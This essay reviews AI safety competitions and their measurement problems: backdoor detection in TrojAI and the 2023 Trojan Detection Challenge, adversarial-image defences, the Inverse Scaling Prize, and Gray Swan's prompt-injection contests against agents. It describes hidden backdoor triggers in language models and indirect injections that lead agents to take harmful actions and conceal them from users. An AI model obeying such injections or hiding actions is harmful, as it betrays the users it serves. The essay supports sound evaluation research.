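The most elaborate safety contest with hidden tests was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It concerned trojans, or backdoors: behaviours that an attacker hides in a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an image classifier might read traffic signs correctly unless a sign carries a small red polygon. The programme began in 2020 and paid research teams to build detectors, while also keeping a leaderboard open to outsiders. (It was separate from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge.)

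*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of rounds, most of which dealt with one type of model. In a detection round, each team received a set of training models and wrote a program to examine a model and estimate the probability that the model contained a backdoor. Over the programme, the evaluators produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

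The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tested the detectors on a sequestered server, meaning one that holds data the teams can't see. A test worked as follows:

1. The team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file and uploaded it.
2. NIST's system copied the file to a virtual machine (an isolated computer simulated within a larger one) and cut off network access.
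3. The detector examined the test models without any human help.
4. The system posted the score on the leaderboard, and the team could submit again after roughly 12 hours.

This arrangement stopped teams from inspecting the test models by hand or copying them, but teams could still overfit because they saw their scores and could adjust the next version. TrojAI's "test set" therefore worked like a public test set on Kaggle. For 22 of the 27 datasets, the evaluators also kept a "holdout" set, usually of the same size, which served as the hidden set.

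#### Did the detectors overfit?

In a chapter called "Detector Overfitting", the evaluators compared the scores of entries from the February 2021 round on image classifiers, which had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. Several detectors scored much higher on the training models than on the other two sets. One team's second, third and fourth submissions scored very well in training and poorly elsewhere. Its fifth did worse in training but well enough on the test set to meet the round's target. But entries did not score clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the evaluators found no sign that teams had exploited their leaderboard scores.

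This result agrees with the Kaggle evidence, but it comes from one round out of more than twenty, and the programme had already studied that type of model for three rounds. The evaluators show graphs for three groups of submissions and judge them by eye, without a statistical test. With 288 models in each set, a gap of a few percentage points in accuracy would be hard to tell from chance.

The same chapter contains a harder test, in which the evaluators ran detectors from three image-classifier rounds on one another's models. The models and triggers varied between rounds. One team's detectors did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Another's did well in February 2021 but not on the two earlier rounds. The best team's detectors became more general over time, and its February 2021 entries also worked well on the August 2020 models and passably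 on the December ones. As with ImageNet, performance fell little on a new sample of the same kind but a lot when the data changed modestly.

Teams also adapted to the scoring rule. The early rounds used cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a detector gave to the right answer, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.69 per model. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor scores 2.3, and one that says 99% scores 4.6. Teams learned to cap their probabilities to avoid the largest penalties, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at distinguishing clean models from backdoored ones. TrojAI eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure because capping doesn't improve it.

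ROC-AUC can still make a detector look more reliable than it would be in practice, because it does not depend on how rare backdoors are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, where about half the models have backdoors, nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be correct. If only one model in a hundred had a backdoor, the same detector would raise 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones per 1,000 models.

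#### How much of the problem the rounds covered

Backdoored models can vary in their architecture, their training, and the shape and position of the trigger, among other things. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they chose to study allowed about 900 million different models. They analysed about 300, or 0.00003% of the total. Training more would have taken a lot of computing time, since even a simple image model took 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

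300 models drawn at random would give a usable estimate of a detector's average accuracy even though they are a tiny percentage of the total, just as an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. But the actual sample was unbalanced and too small to show which combinations of settings defeat a detector. An attacker needs only one such combination, and may also use a kind of backdoor that the evaluators never included.

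The evaluators tried to find out what makes a backdoor hard to detect, but their findings conflicted between rounds. In the February 2021 round, detectors struggled more with models that had lower accuracy on their ordinary task. In the September 2022 round, which had a better-balanced set of models, they struggled more with models that had higher accuracy. The report is also inconsistent about the February 2021 round. Its analysis links missed backdoors to triggers that appeared in a larger fraction of the training data, but its summary links them to triggers that appeared in a smaller fraction. Findings like these need testing on a new sample before anyone relies on them.

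#### The language-model rounds

TrojAI's results on large language models were much worse. In the October 2024 round, every detector scored below 0.6 on ROC-AUC, not far above guessing. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, so a program that answered 50% every time would have done better on that measure. In the September 2022 image round, 96 submissions from six teams had reached at least 0.85 ROC-AUC. Another round in October 2024, on small models trained to steer a simulated robot, produced eight detectors that averaged 0.95, so the teams had not simply become worse.

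At least two things could explain the failure. Language models are far larger than the image models, and a trigger can be almost any phrase, so searching for it takes a lot of computation. The teams also had only 11 training models, compared with 1,007 in February 2021, because the evaluators had deliberately reduced the training sets over time and large models cost more to make. The round's results don't show which mattered more, but they do show that success on image classifiers is weak evidence of success on language models, which are the systems most people now worry about.

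The backdoors did leave traces in the internal activity of some language models. In a separate experiment on 40 models made for an earlier round, the evaluators trained simple classifiers on this activity to recognise when a backdoor was active. The best classifier for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. However, the evaluators trained these classifiers on inputs containing the trigger, and finding the trigger is most of a defender's problem.

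None of the language-model rounds had a holdout set, so nobody can measure overfitting in them. Overfitting matters little when every detector fails, but it would matter if a later detector scored well on the same 136 test models.

### Are competitions a "gold standard"?

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that contests are the most rigorous way to test generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). They accept the Kaggle and ImageNet findings, which they say surprised them, and conclude that overfitting is not the main danger. They worry more about leakage, where a model has access to information it should not have, such as test questions that appeared in its training data. Because a language model's training data may include much of the internet, they propose treating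 any test as leaked once someone has posted it online or sent it to a company's model.

Leaks can be very hard to spot. In a Kaggle contest on finding extraterrestrial signals, the organisers inserted artificial signals into real telescope data but stored them at a lower numerical precision than the background, and this tiny difference was enough to identify them. TrojAI faced a similar risk because its backdoors were also artificial. When evaluators made many models by adjusting one public model, detectors could compare each with the original and look for odd changes, which made the task much easier. The evaluators therefore trained models from scratch where they could, but this was too expensive for language models.

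Sculley and colleagues recommend several safeguards, which the two most recent safety contests used to different extents:

| Safeguard | TrojAI | NTIRE 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers run entries on data that entrants never receive | Yes, on a server without network access | Only for the top seven entries |
| Nobody knows the answers before the deadline | No | No |
| The test contains new kinds of task | Partly: new models and triggers in later rounds | Partly: new faking methods and image damage |
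| Organisers collect the test data after the deadline | No, but some detectors later faced models from newer rounds | Not reported |

The second safeguard is the hardest to bring into safety research. Sculley and colleagues cite a contest to predict what proteins do, in which 1,625 teams submitted predictions before laboratories had found the answers. In a contest on backdoors or deepfakes, the organisers must usually create the threat themselves, so they know the answers from the start. They can still keep the answers secret, but the test covers only threats they have thought of.

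Collecting data after the deadline is more practical. In the Konwinski Prize, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, the organisers freeze the entries for three months and then test them on problems reported during that time. A deepfake contest could do the same with fakes made by newly released tools. TrojAI's evaluators did something similar when they ran older detectors on models from later rounds, and they found weaknesses that the holdout set had not revealed.

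The case for calling contests a gold standard is therefore strongest when limited to the claim that a well-run contest can fairly compare many entries on a task that is new to all of them. All the authors worked at Kaggle, which Google owns, and they support the broader claim with selected examples. In one, winning models for predicting how vaccine molecules degrade also worked on much longer molecules than those in the contest. But the authors list the link between contest results and real-world performance, which is what matters most in a safety contest, as a subject for future research.

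They also acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce a result if the test data must stay secret. They would give up some reproducibility to prevent leaks and rely on repeating the process with fresh data. Repeating the process can fail for mundane reasons, as it did in TrojAI. Its evaluators tried to run detectors from earlier rounds on the September 2022 image models to measure the field's progress, but the detectors they tried could not load the newer models because PyTorch, the software library the detectors relied on, had changed.

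## Later tests of prize-winning safety results

A hidden test set can show that an entry works on new data of the same kind, but not whether it would withstand a stronger attack or whether a finding applies to next year's models. Those questions need a later test. A winning result can fail that test because it was wrong, because it held only under conditions like those of the contest, or because it was true only of the models available at the time. Three safety contests have left enough later evidence to tell which of these happened.

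### The 2017 contest on defending image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to notice. By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences, but a defence that survives its inventor's own attacks may not survive other people's. As Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, this is why the research group Google Brain organised a contest at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference, in which independent teams attacked one another's classifiers. It worked as follows:

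1. Teams submitted programs that either altered images or classified them.
2. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images. They limited how far an attack could change each pixel to 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.
3. They ran all 107 defences on the altered images and gave a defence one point for each correct label.
4. They ranked the defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks.

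Attackers could not see or query the defences, so their attacks had to work on unknown classifiers. After the contest, the organisers also calculated how well each defence did against the attack that hurt it most.

| Rank | Team | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
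| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Each defence's score was averaged over so many attacks that one bad result barely changed it. The raw scores imply that 145 attacks counted, so the one that cut the winner's accuracy to 11.8% lowered its average by only about 0.6 percentage points. Many attacks were also weak. About half of the 91 entries that tried to cause any wrong label did worse than a simple attack the organisers supplied. If the organisers had ranked defences by their worst case, the entry in 24th place would have won.

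#### Attackers who know the defence

The winning team, from Tsinghua University, put a second neural network in front of the classifier to clean up each image. An attacker with copies of both networks can treat them as a single system and look for changes to the image that survive the cleaning.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tried this at DeepMind in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The winning defence was 75% accurate against attacks designed for the undefended classifier. When they attacked the whole system, changing each pixel by at most 2 steps, its accuracy fell to 0%. The runner-up's accuracy fell from 36% to about 1%. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, also reduced the winner's accuracy to 0%, with changes of up to 4 steps. Both results were out by April 2018, about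 six months after the contest closed.

The winners had claimed more than the contest tested. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) says their method makes a classifier more robust to "white-box" attacks, which normally means that the attacker knows the whole model. They acknowledge in a footnote that the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence. CVPR, a leading peer-reviewed conference on computer vision, still accepted the paper, so peer review did not stop the broader claim, which was wrong in the usual sense of "white-box".

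#### Was the contest's own result wrong?

Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who entered the next year's contest, accept in *CAAD 2018* that the winning defence fails against attackers who know it. But they think the 2017 scores did demonstrate robustness to the attacks then available to attackers without access to the model. Uesato and colleagues agree that the contest helped drive progress against these weaker attackers.

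Athalye and Carlini reply that protection against an attacker who does not know about the defence is not useful, because any serious attacker would expect one. The contest's rules strengthen their point, because teams had to publish their code, and anyone who later used the winning defence relied on a method that attackers could study.

Even the modest claim soon failed, when a 2018 attack by Sharma and colleagues fooled the winning defence on all 1,000 test images. They built the attack without using the winner's cleaning network. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the defence, because the 2018 rules allowed changes of up to 32 steps, twice the old maximum. The attackers had also trained on public models that included two of the winning defence's four classifiers.

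Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) report in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that the winning defence from the 2017 contest had an accuracy of 0.04% against the contest's five strongest attacks. They counted an image as correct only if the defence withstood all five. Without the two most damaging attacks, its accuracy was 13.4%.

The 0.04% should not replace the original score of 95.3%, because Xie and colleagues allowed changes of 32 steps and used a counting rule that lowers every score. For example, a defence that withstands each of five attacks on 90% of images would withstand all five on 59% if its errors were independent. They were also promoting a rival defence, which scored up to 49.5% on the same test, and Xie had come second in 2017. But the contest's own data support the main point. The winner labelled only 11.8% of images correctly against its worst attack,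 so it could not have withstood every attack on more than that share.

The 2018 contest adopted the all-or-nothing rule. An entry based on the method of Xie and colleagues won with 50.6% against 48 attacks, the runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other team scored below 10%. The winners also tested their model against attackers with full access to it, and its accuracy was 56.0% after a short search and 40.4% after a longer one. These attackers had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, so the results are not directly comparable with the 0% for the 2017 winner. They still suggest that a stricter scoring rule selected a better defence.

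The 2017 result was therefore correct but narrow. It measured average accuracy against a particular set of uninformed attackers, and the organisers warned that the best defences remained vulnerable. The same problem occurred outside contests. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide co-written by two of the 2017 organisers, says that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

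### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models do better on most tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from 27 June to 27 October 2022, offered a total of $250,000 for tasks on which they do worse, according to the organisers' announcement of the second-round winners. The organisers hoped to find cases where training encourages bad behaviour. For instance, a model that learns to predict human writing also learns to predict human mistakes, and a larger model may learn them better.

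*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, in which each entrant submitted at least 300 test examples, results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and an argument for the task's importance. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win just by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They also had contractors answer a sample of the questions to check the answer keys, because better models would disagree with a wrong key more often, which would produce inverse scaling by itself. For every winning task, the contractors agreed with the key at least 98% of the time.

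The judges considered how strong the trend was, whether it appeared across different models, and the task's importance, novelty, coverage and reproducibility. Of 99 submissions over two rounds, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. None met the criteria for a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes for the trends in the winning tasks. In four tasks (Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine and Prompt Injection), larger models may rely too much on familiar text and too little on their instructions. In Modus Tollens, they may imitate a common human error in logic. In another four (Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs and Into the Unknown), they may solve an easier problem that resembles the real one. In Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, the examples in the prompt may mislead them even though the examples are correct.

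#### The test on a larger model

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Tay and Le, 2022) ran the tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained with almost five times as much computation as the most heavily trained contest model the paper lists. The table shows accuracy in percent by number of parameters, except for Prompt Injection, which is scored by loss, so lower is better.

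| Task | What the model must do | 1bn | 8bn | 62bn | 540bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence, including its mistakes | 95 | 91 | 97 | 98 |
| Memo Trap | End a well-known phrase with a different word | 56 | 38 | 44 | 58 |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | 71 | 69 | 62 | 52 |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | Copy a sentence without obeying a command in it | 0.14 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 0.38 |
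| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid logical argument | 100 | 0 | 13 | 51 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | 3 | 1 | 7 | 24 |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | 43 | 46 | 29 | 40 |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | 41 | 38 | 35 | 74 |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds useful information | 49 | 51 | 24 | 48 |
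| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46 | 21 | 45 | 88 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem after misleading examples | 8 | 24 | 44 | 90 |

On most tasks, accuracy fell and then recovered as models got larger, which the researchers call U-shaped scaling. They tentatively suggest that small models answer more or less at random, medium-sized ones solve an easier problem, and large ones solve the intended problem. In Hindsight Neglect, for example, a medium-sized model's answer may reflect only the gambler's loss, while a larger model correctly identifies the bet as a good one.

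The follow-up's headline changed in every version:

- **First preprint.** It covered the four winners from the first round and found that three had become U-shaped. But the researchers had changed the prompts, in some cases by adding a worked example.
- **Second preprint.** After an objection from Ethan Perez, one of the prize's organisers, they used the original prompts, and only two of the four were U-shaped.
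- **Third preprint.** It covered all eleven tasks and described ten as U-shaped, although its own results show one of those ten improving steadily.
- **Conference paper.** Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in the peer-reviewed *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, count four tasks as still inverse, six as U-shaped and one as improving.

Zhou and colleagues say that most revisions between preprint and publication are minor, but this one raised the number of surviving cases of inverse scaling from one, in the third preprint, to four. The count is hard to settle partly because the labels depend on small differences. In the third preprint's figures, the largest model did worse than the smallest on five tasks, but on NeQA and Into the Unknown the gap was three points or less, which could be due to chance. The final version was not a fully independent check, because it added an author, Najoung Kim,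 who had worked on the prize paper.

A U-shaped curve does not mean that the largest model has mastered a task. Wei and colleagues point out that on five tasks its accuracy was still not much better than guessing. A small model's high score can also be misleading. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so the smallest model could score 100% without any grasp of logic by always favouring that word.

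The result also depends on how the model answers. When the researchers had PaLM write out its reasoning on the four first-round tasks, none showed inverse scaling. The largest model scored 100% on two of them, 94% on a third and 85% on NeQA.

McKenzie and colleagues received early GPT-4 scores on five tasks through private correspondence, and the results were mixed. GPT-4 was almost perfect on Modus Tollens and did well on Into the Unknown, but on Memo Trap it did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

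#### Work on newer models

Later research has extended the idea to new tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer, and cites the prize as a motivation. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in ordinary benchmarks on which larger models do worse, across the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The problems made up 4–11% of each benchmark. On them, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. If the researchers chose these problems using the same scores, some of the gap comes from selection, because a few problems will favour smaller models by chance.

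Neither result shows how current models would do on the original eleven tasks. A new test would need new questions, because the organisers put the winning datasets online and later models may have trained on them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the 2023 results for Hindsight Neglect as an example of inverse scaling, although PaLM had already reached 88% on that task.

Most of the prize's findings were true for the models of the time. The trends appeared in most of the model families the organisers tested, including the private ones. But those families all stopped at similar amounts of training, so the organisers could not tell whether the trends would continue beyond that point. Entrants had also looked for tasks on which larger versions of GPT-3 did worse, which favoured tasks where performance happened to fall at the sizes then available.

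### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

In the third contest, the winning score itself was hard to interpret. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge asked teams to recover hidden triggers from a language model. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers had trained the model to produce 100 target texts, each in response to ten different triggers. Teams received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. That is easier than a real investigation, where a defender would not usually know what the backdoor makes the model do.

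The organisers ranked the entries by the average of two measures. Both use BLEU, a score from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the words and short phrases that two texts share.

- **Recall** measures whether a team found the planted triggers. For each true trigger, the scorer takes the most similar guess and records its BLEU score, then averages these scores over all the triggers.
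- **Reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR)** measures whether the guesses work. The scorer gives each guess to the model and uses BLEU to compare the output with the target text.

A guess can produce the chosen output without resembling any planted trigger, because language models accept an enormous number of inputs and a computer search can often find one that happens to work. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) reports a REASR of about 0.99 for the challenge's smaller model but a recall of about 0.17. The 2024 paper reports a best recall of about 0.16.

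The best methods had a recall of 0.17, compared with about 0.14 for random guessing. The random guesses were sentences of the same general kind as the known triggers, and ordinary sentences share enough words to earn partial credit. The best methods therefore closed only about 3% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score.

A leaderboard therefore needs a trivial baseline, the score of a method that makes no real attempt at the task. The combined score makes the problem worse. A team with a REASR of 0.99 and a recall of 0.17 would score 0.58, while a team with the same REASR and a recall no better than guessing would score 0.565. Almost all of the score would come from finding inputs that work rather than from finding the ones somebody had planted.

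REASR also needs a baseline, and the natural one is the same search run on a copy of the model without backdoors. If the search found working inputs there too, a high REASR would not be evidence that a model had been tampered with.

The contest's negative result is more convincing than its high scores. Teams could make the model produce the target texts, but they could barely recover the planted triggers, even when they knew the targets. This is consistent with the failure of TrojAI's detectors on large language models. But the contest figures come from two works by the same lead author, so they don't independently confirm each other.

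In a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on trustworthy machine learning, the organisers planted backdoors in language models trained to refuse harmful requests. They scored each proposed trigger by how harmful the model's answers became. This measure is closer to REASR than to recall, because a trigger can score well without being the planted one. The scores therefore can't be compared with a recall of 0.17, and a better score would not show that teams had become better at recovering hidden triggers.

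### Which results get a second test

Other researchers chose prominent results to retest, so these cases do not give a failure rate for prize-winning research. Uesato and colleagues tested the top two of 107 defences, and Wei and colleagues tested the 11 winners from 99 submissions to the Inverse Scaling Prize.

The choice of which entries to retest could make competition results look either less or more reliable than they are. The top entry among many has often been lucky, so its score is more likely to fall in a later test. A winner that fails a retest also makes a more striking paper than one that holds up. But winners have already passed some checks, and the entries that nobody retests may be worse.

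Uesato and colleagues tested five defences, and four failed. The fifth, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples, was 47% accurate against the standard attack and 51% accurate against their alternative. But they chose the five to illustrate different approaches, and they expected the four to fail. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to draw entries at random from a contest and retest all of them, including those that won nothing.

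## What public red-teaming competitions measure

The attack success rate from a red-teaming competition depends on the model, but also on who attacked it, how long they kept trying, and what the organisers counted as an attempt and as a success. Gray Swan has published enough detail about two of its contests to show how much these other factors matter.

### Two contests on AI agents

Both contests tested AI agents, models that use tools such as email, web browsers or code editors to carry out tasks. An attacker can give an agent instructions directly in the chat or place them in something the agent will read, such as a web page. Researchers call the second approach indirect prompt injection.

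*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest that allowed both direct and indirect attacks. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke one of its stated policies, for instance by revealing another person's medical records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that allowed only indirect attacks and used a stricter definition of success. In most scenarios, the agent had to take a particular harmful action and then give its user a reply that showed no sign of it.

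| | 2025 contest | Contest published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

### One contest, several rates

In the 2026 contest, entrants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The 8,648 successes were therefore 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

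Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate per attempt. This is better than a rate per submission, because entrants mostly submitted attacks that already looked promising. But the rate per attempt may be slightly too low, since an attack that worked counts as a failure if nobody submitted it.

The 2025 success rate also depends on the denominator. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, but Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions. If that figure weights models by their number of sessions, there were about 490,000 sessions, with three or four attempts in each on average. The 12.7% from 2025 is not directly comparable with the 12.8% from 2026, which is a share of submissions.

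Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in 2025 (direct ones in 5.7%) and in 3.2% of attempts in 2026. The drop in the indirect rate does not mean that agents became eight times safer, because the models, the denominator and the definition of success all changed.

The 2026 contest's most and least vulnerable models show how the choice of measure affects a comparison:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
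|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Attempts that led to the harmful action, hidden from the user or not | About 16% | About 2% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |

Attacks on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often per attempt as attacks on Claude, but entrants broke Gemini in fewer than three times as many scenarios. The middle row shows the effect of requiring concealment. Only about half of Gemini's harmful actions and a quarter of Claude's also passed the concealment test on the final reply. (Claude's 2% is its success rate divided by that quarter.) A company worried about agents deleting files would care about the middle row, since the damage is the same whether or not the user notices straight away.

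In Gray Swan's announcement, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) used the broadest measure, whether a model failed at least once, and wrote that "no model came out clean". That is true, but the result was almost certain in a contest this large. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, and even a model that failed on average only once in 10,000 attempts would have had a 70% chance of failing at least once.

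### From one attempt to a hundred

A real attacker can try more than once, so a low rate per attempt may give false comfort. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At the 2025 contest's average of 3.4%, this gives about 97% for 100 attempts. At Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5%, it gives about 39%.

These figures depend on the assumption of independence, which later tests contradict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives further results in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Some come from a fixed set of attacks that entrants devised in a later Gray Swan contest. Others come from Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks by trial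 and error. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, fixed attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, fixed attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Shade | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
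| Claude Opus 4.8, Shade | 7.03% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.5% |

The measured figure is lower than the formula's in every case, and the gap is widest for large numbers of attempts. This is probably mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose 6.8% of attempts succeed in half of the scenarios and none succeed in the other half. The average rate is still 3.4%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would produce at least one success only about 50% of the time. Any variation of this kind makes the true figure lower than the formula's.

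Attempts by one person also tend to resemble one another, so if the first version of an idea fails, the next ten probably will too. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but an attack that differed by a single character still counted as new. They later found 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one person, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated.

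Learning has the opposite effect, because an entrant who sees why an attack failed can improve the next one. In the 2026 contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with a few steeper stretches where someone may have found a method that others reused. The steady rate is weak evidence about whether attempts are independent, because it pools hundreds of people and dozens of scenarios.

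The figures of 97% and 39% are therefore probably too high for an attacker who must succeed in one particular scenario, and may be too low for one who can choose the target. In the example above, an attacker who knew which scenarios were easy would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

The number of attempts needed to find an attack also differs from how often the attack works once found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, and many failed the second time, even on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attack with a 50% chance of working would compromise about 500 of those thousand inboxes, however many attempts it took to find.

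The 2025 contest's most striking finding, that nearly all agents broke most of their policies within 10 to 100 queries, also comes from the rerun. Zou and colleagues replayed 4,700 selected attacks that had already worked on some model, so the result shows what an attacker with a good collection of attacks could do rather than what a typical entrant achieved in 100 attempts.

### A few people behind most of the data

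The 50 most active entrants in the 2026 contest made about 88% of the attempts, averaging about 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for the other 414 entrants. The leading 50 entrants also accounted for about 88% of the successes. If they were also the 50 most active, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and found more attacks because they made more attempts.

This concentration makes the published margins of error too small. For scenarios in which agents used tools such as shopping or calendar software, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is that narrow only if the roughly 90,000 attempts are treated as independent. If the 50 leading entrants each made about 1,600 of these attempts, and the outcomes of any two attempts by the same person had a correlation of 0.01, the interval would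 be about four times as wide.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the attack success rates themselves. The organisers gave each model a random code name that differed for each entrant, so entrants could not easily target a particular company. This was imperfect, since people can sometimes identify an anonymous model by asking it, as Singh and colleagues did on Chatbot Arena. But most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates.

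The rerun gives better evidence for the ranking because every model faced nearly the same attacks. Four models without image support skipped the scenarios that needed it. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding against it. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against it in the contest worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

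The order changed among the most vulnerable models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable in the contest by a wide margin, but in the rerun 45% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The contest probably exaggerated the gap between Gemini and the other models, because entrants chose their own scenarios and Gemini was especially vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded.

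Adding models late causes a similar distortion. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest near the end, when entrants had already practised on other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have raised its attack success rate.

The conditions also differed from normal use. Entrants in the 2026 contest could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which is rarely true of real attackers. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, and the organisers asked developers to disable any separate filters they had added to their services.

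Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. That is too strong, because a more skilled group with more time or a larger prize could have done better under the same rules. The rates measure how often these 464 people succeeded against unfiltered models.

### Judges, sponsors and secret data

In most of the 2026 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. Every score had to exceed 7 for an attack to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Their sample scoring guides label a 7 as a success, so an attack could meet the guide's standard and still be counted as a failure. Moving the threshold would change every model's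 attack success rate and might change the ranking of models with similar rates.

In the 2025 contest, AI systems judged the attacks first, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reviewed difficult appeals. Appeals help correct unfair rejections but are unlikely to catch undeserved successes, because entrants have no reason to report them. *Gray Swan*, a page of third-party notes on the company of that name, records that the company and Anthropic later found and corrected grading errors in the benchmark built from this contest, but it does not give the size of the errors.

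Developers played a large part in both contests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the first. The paper on the second has 31 authors, 17 of whom work for Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic proposed the second contest and advised on its design, and Anthropic's models performed best.

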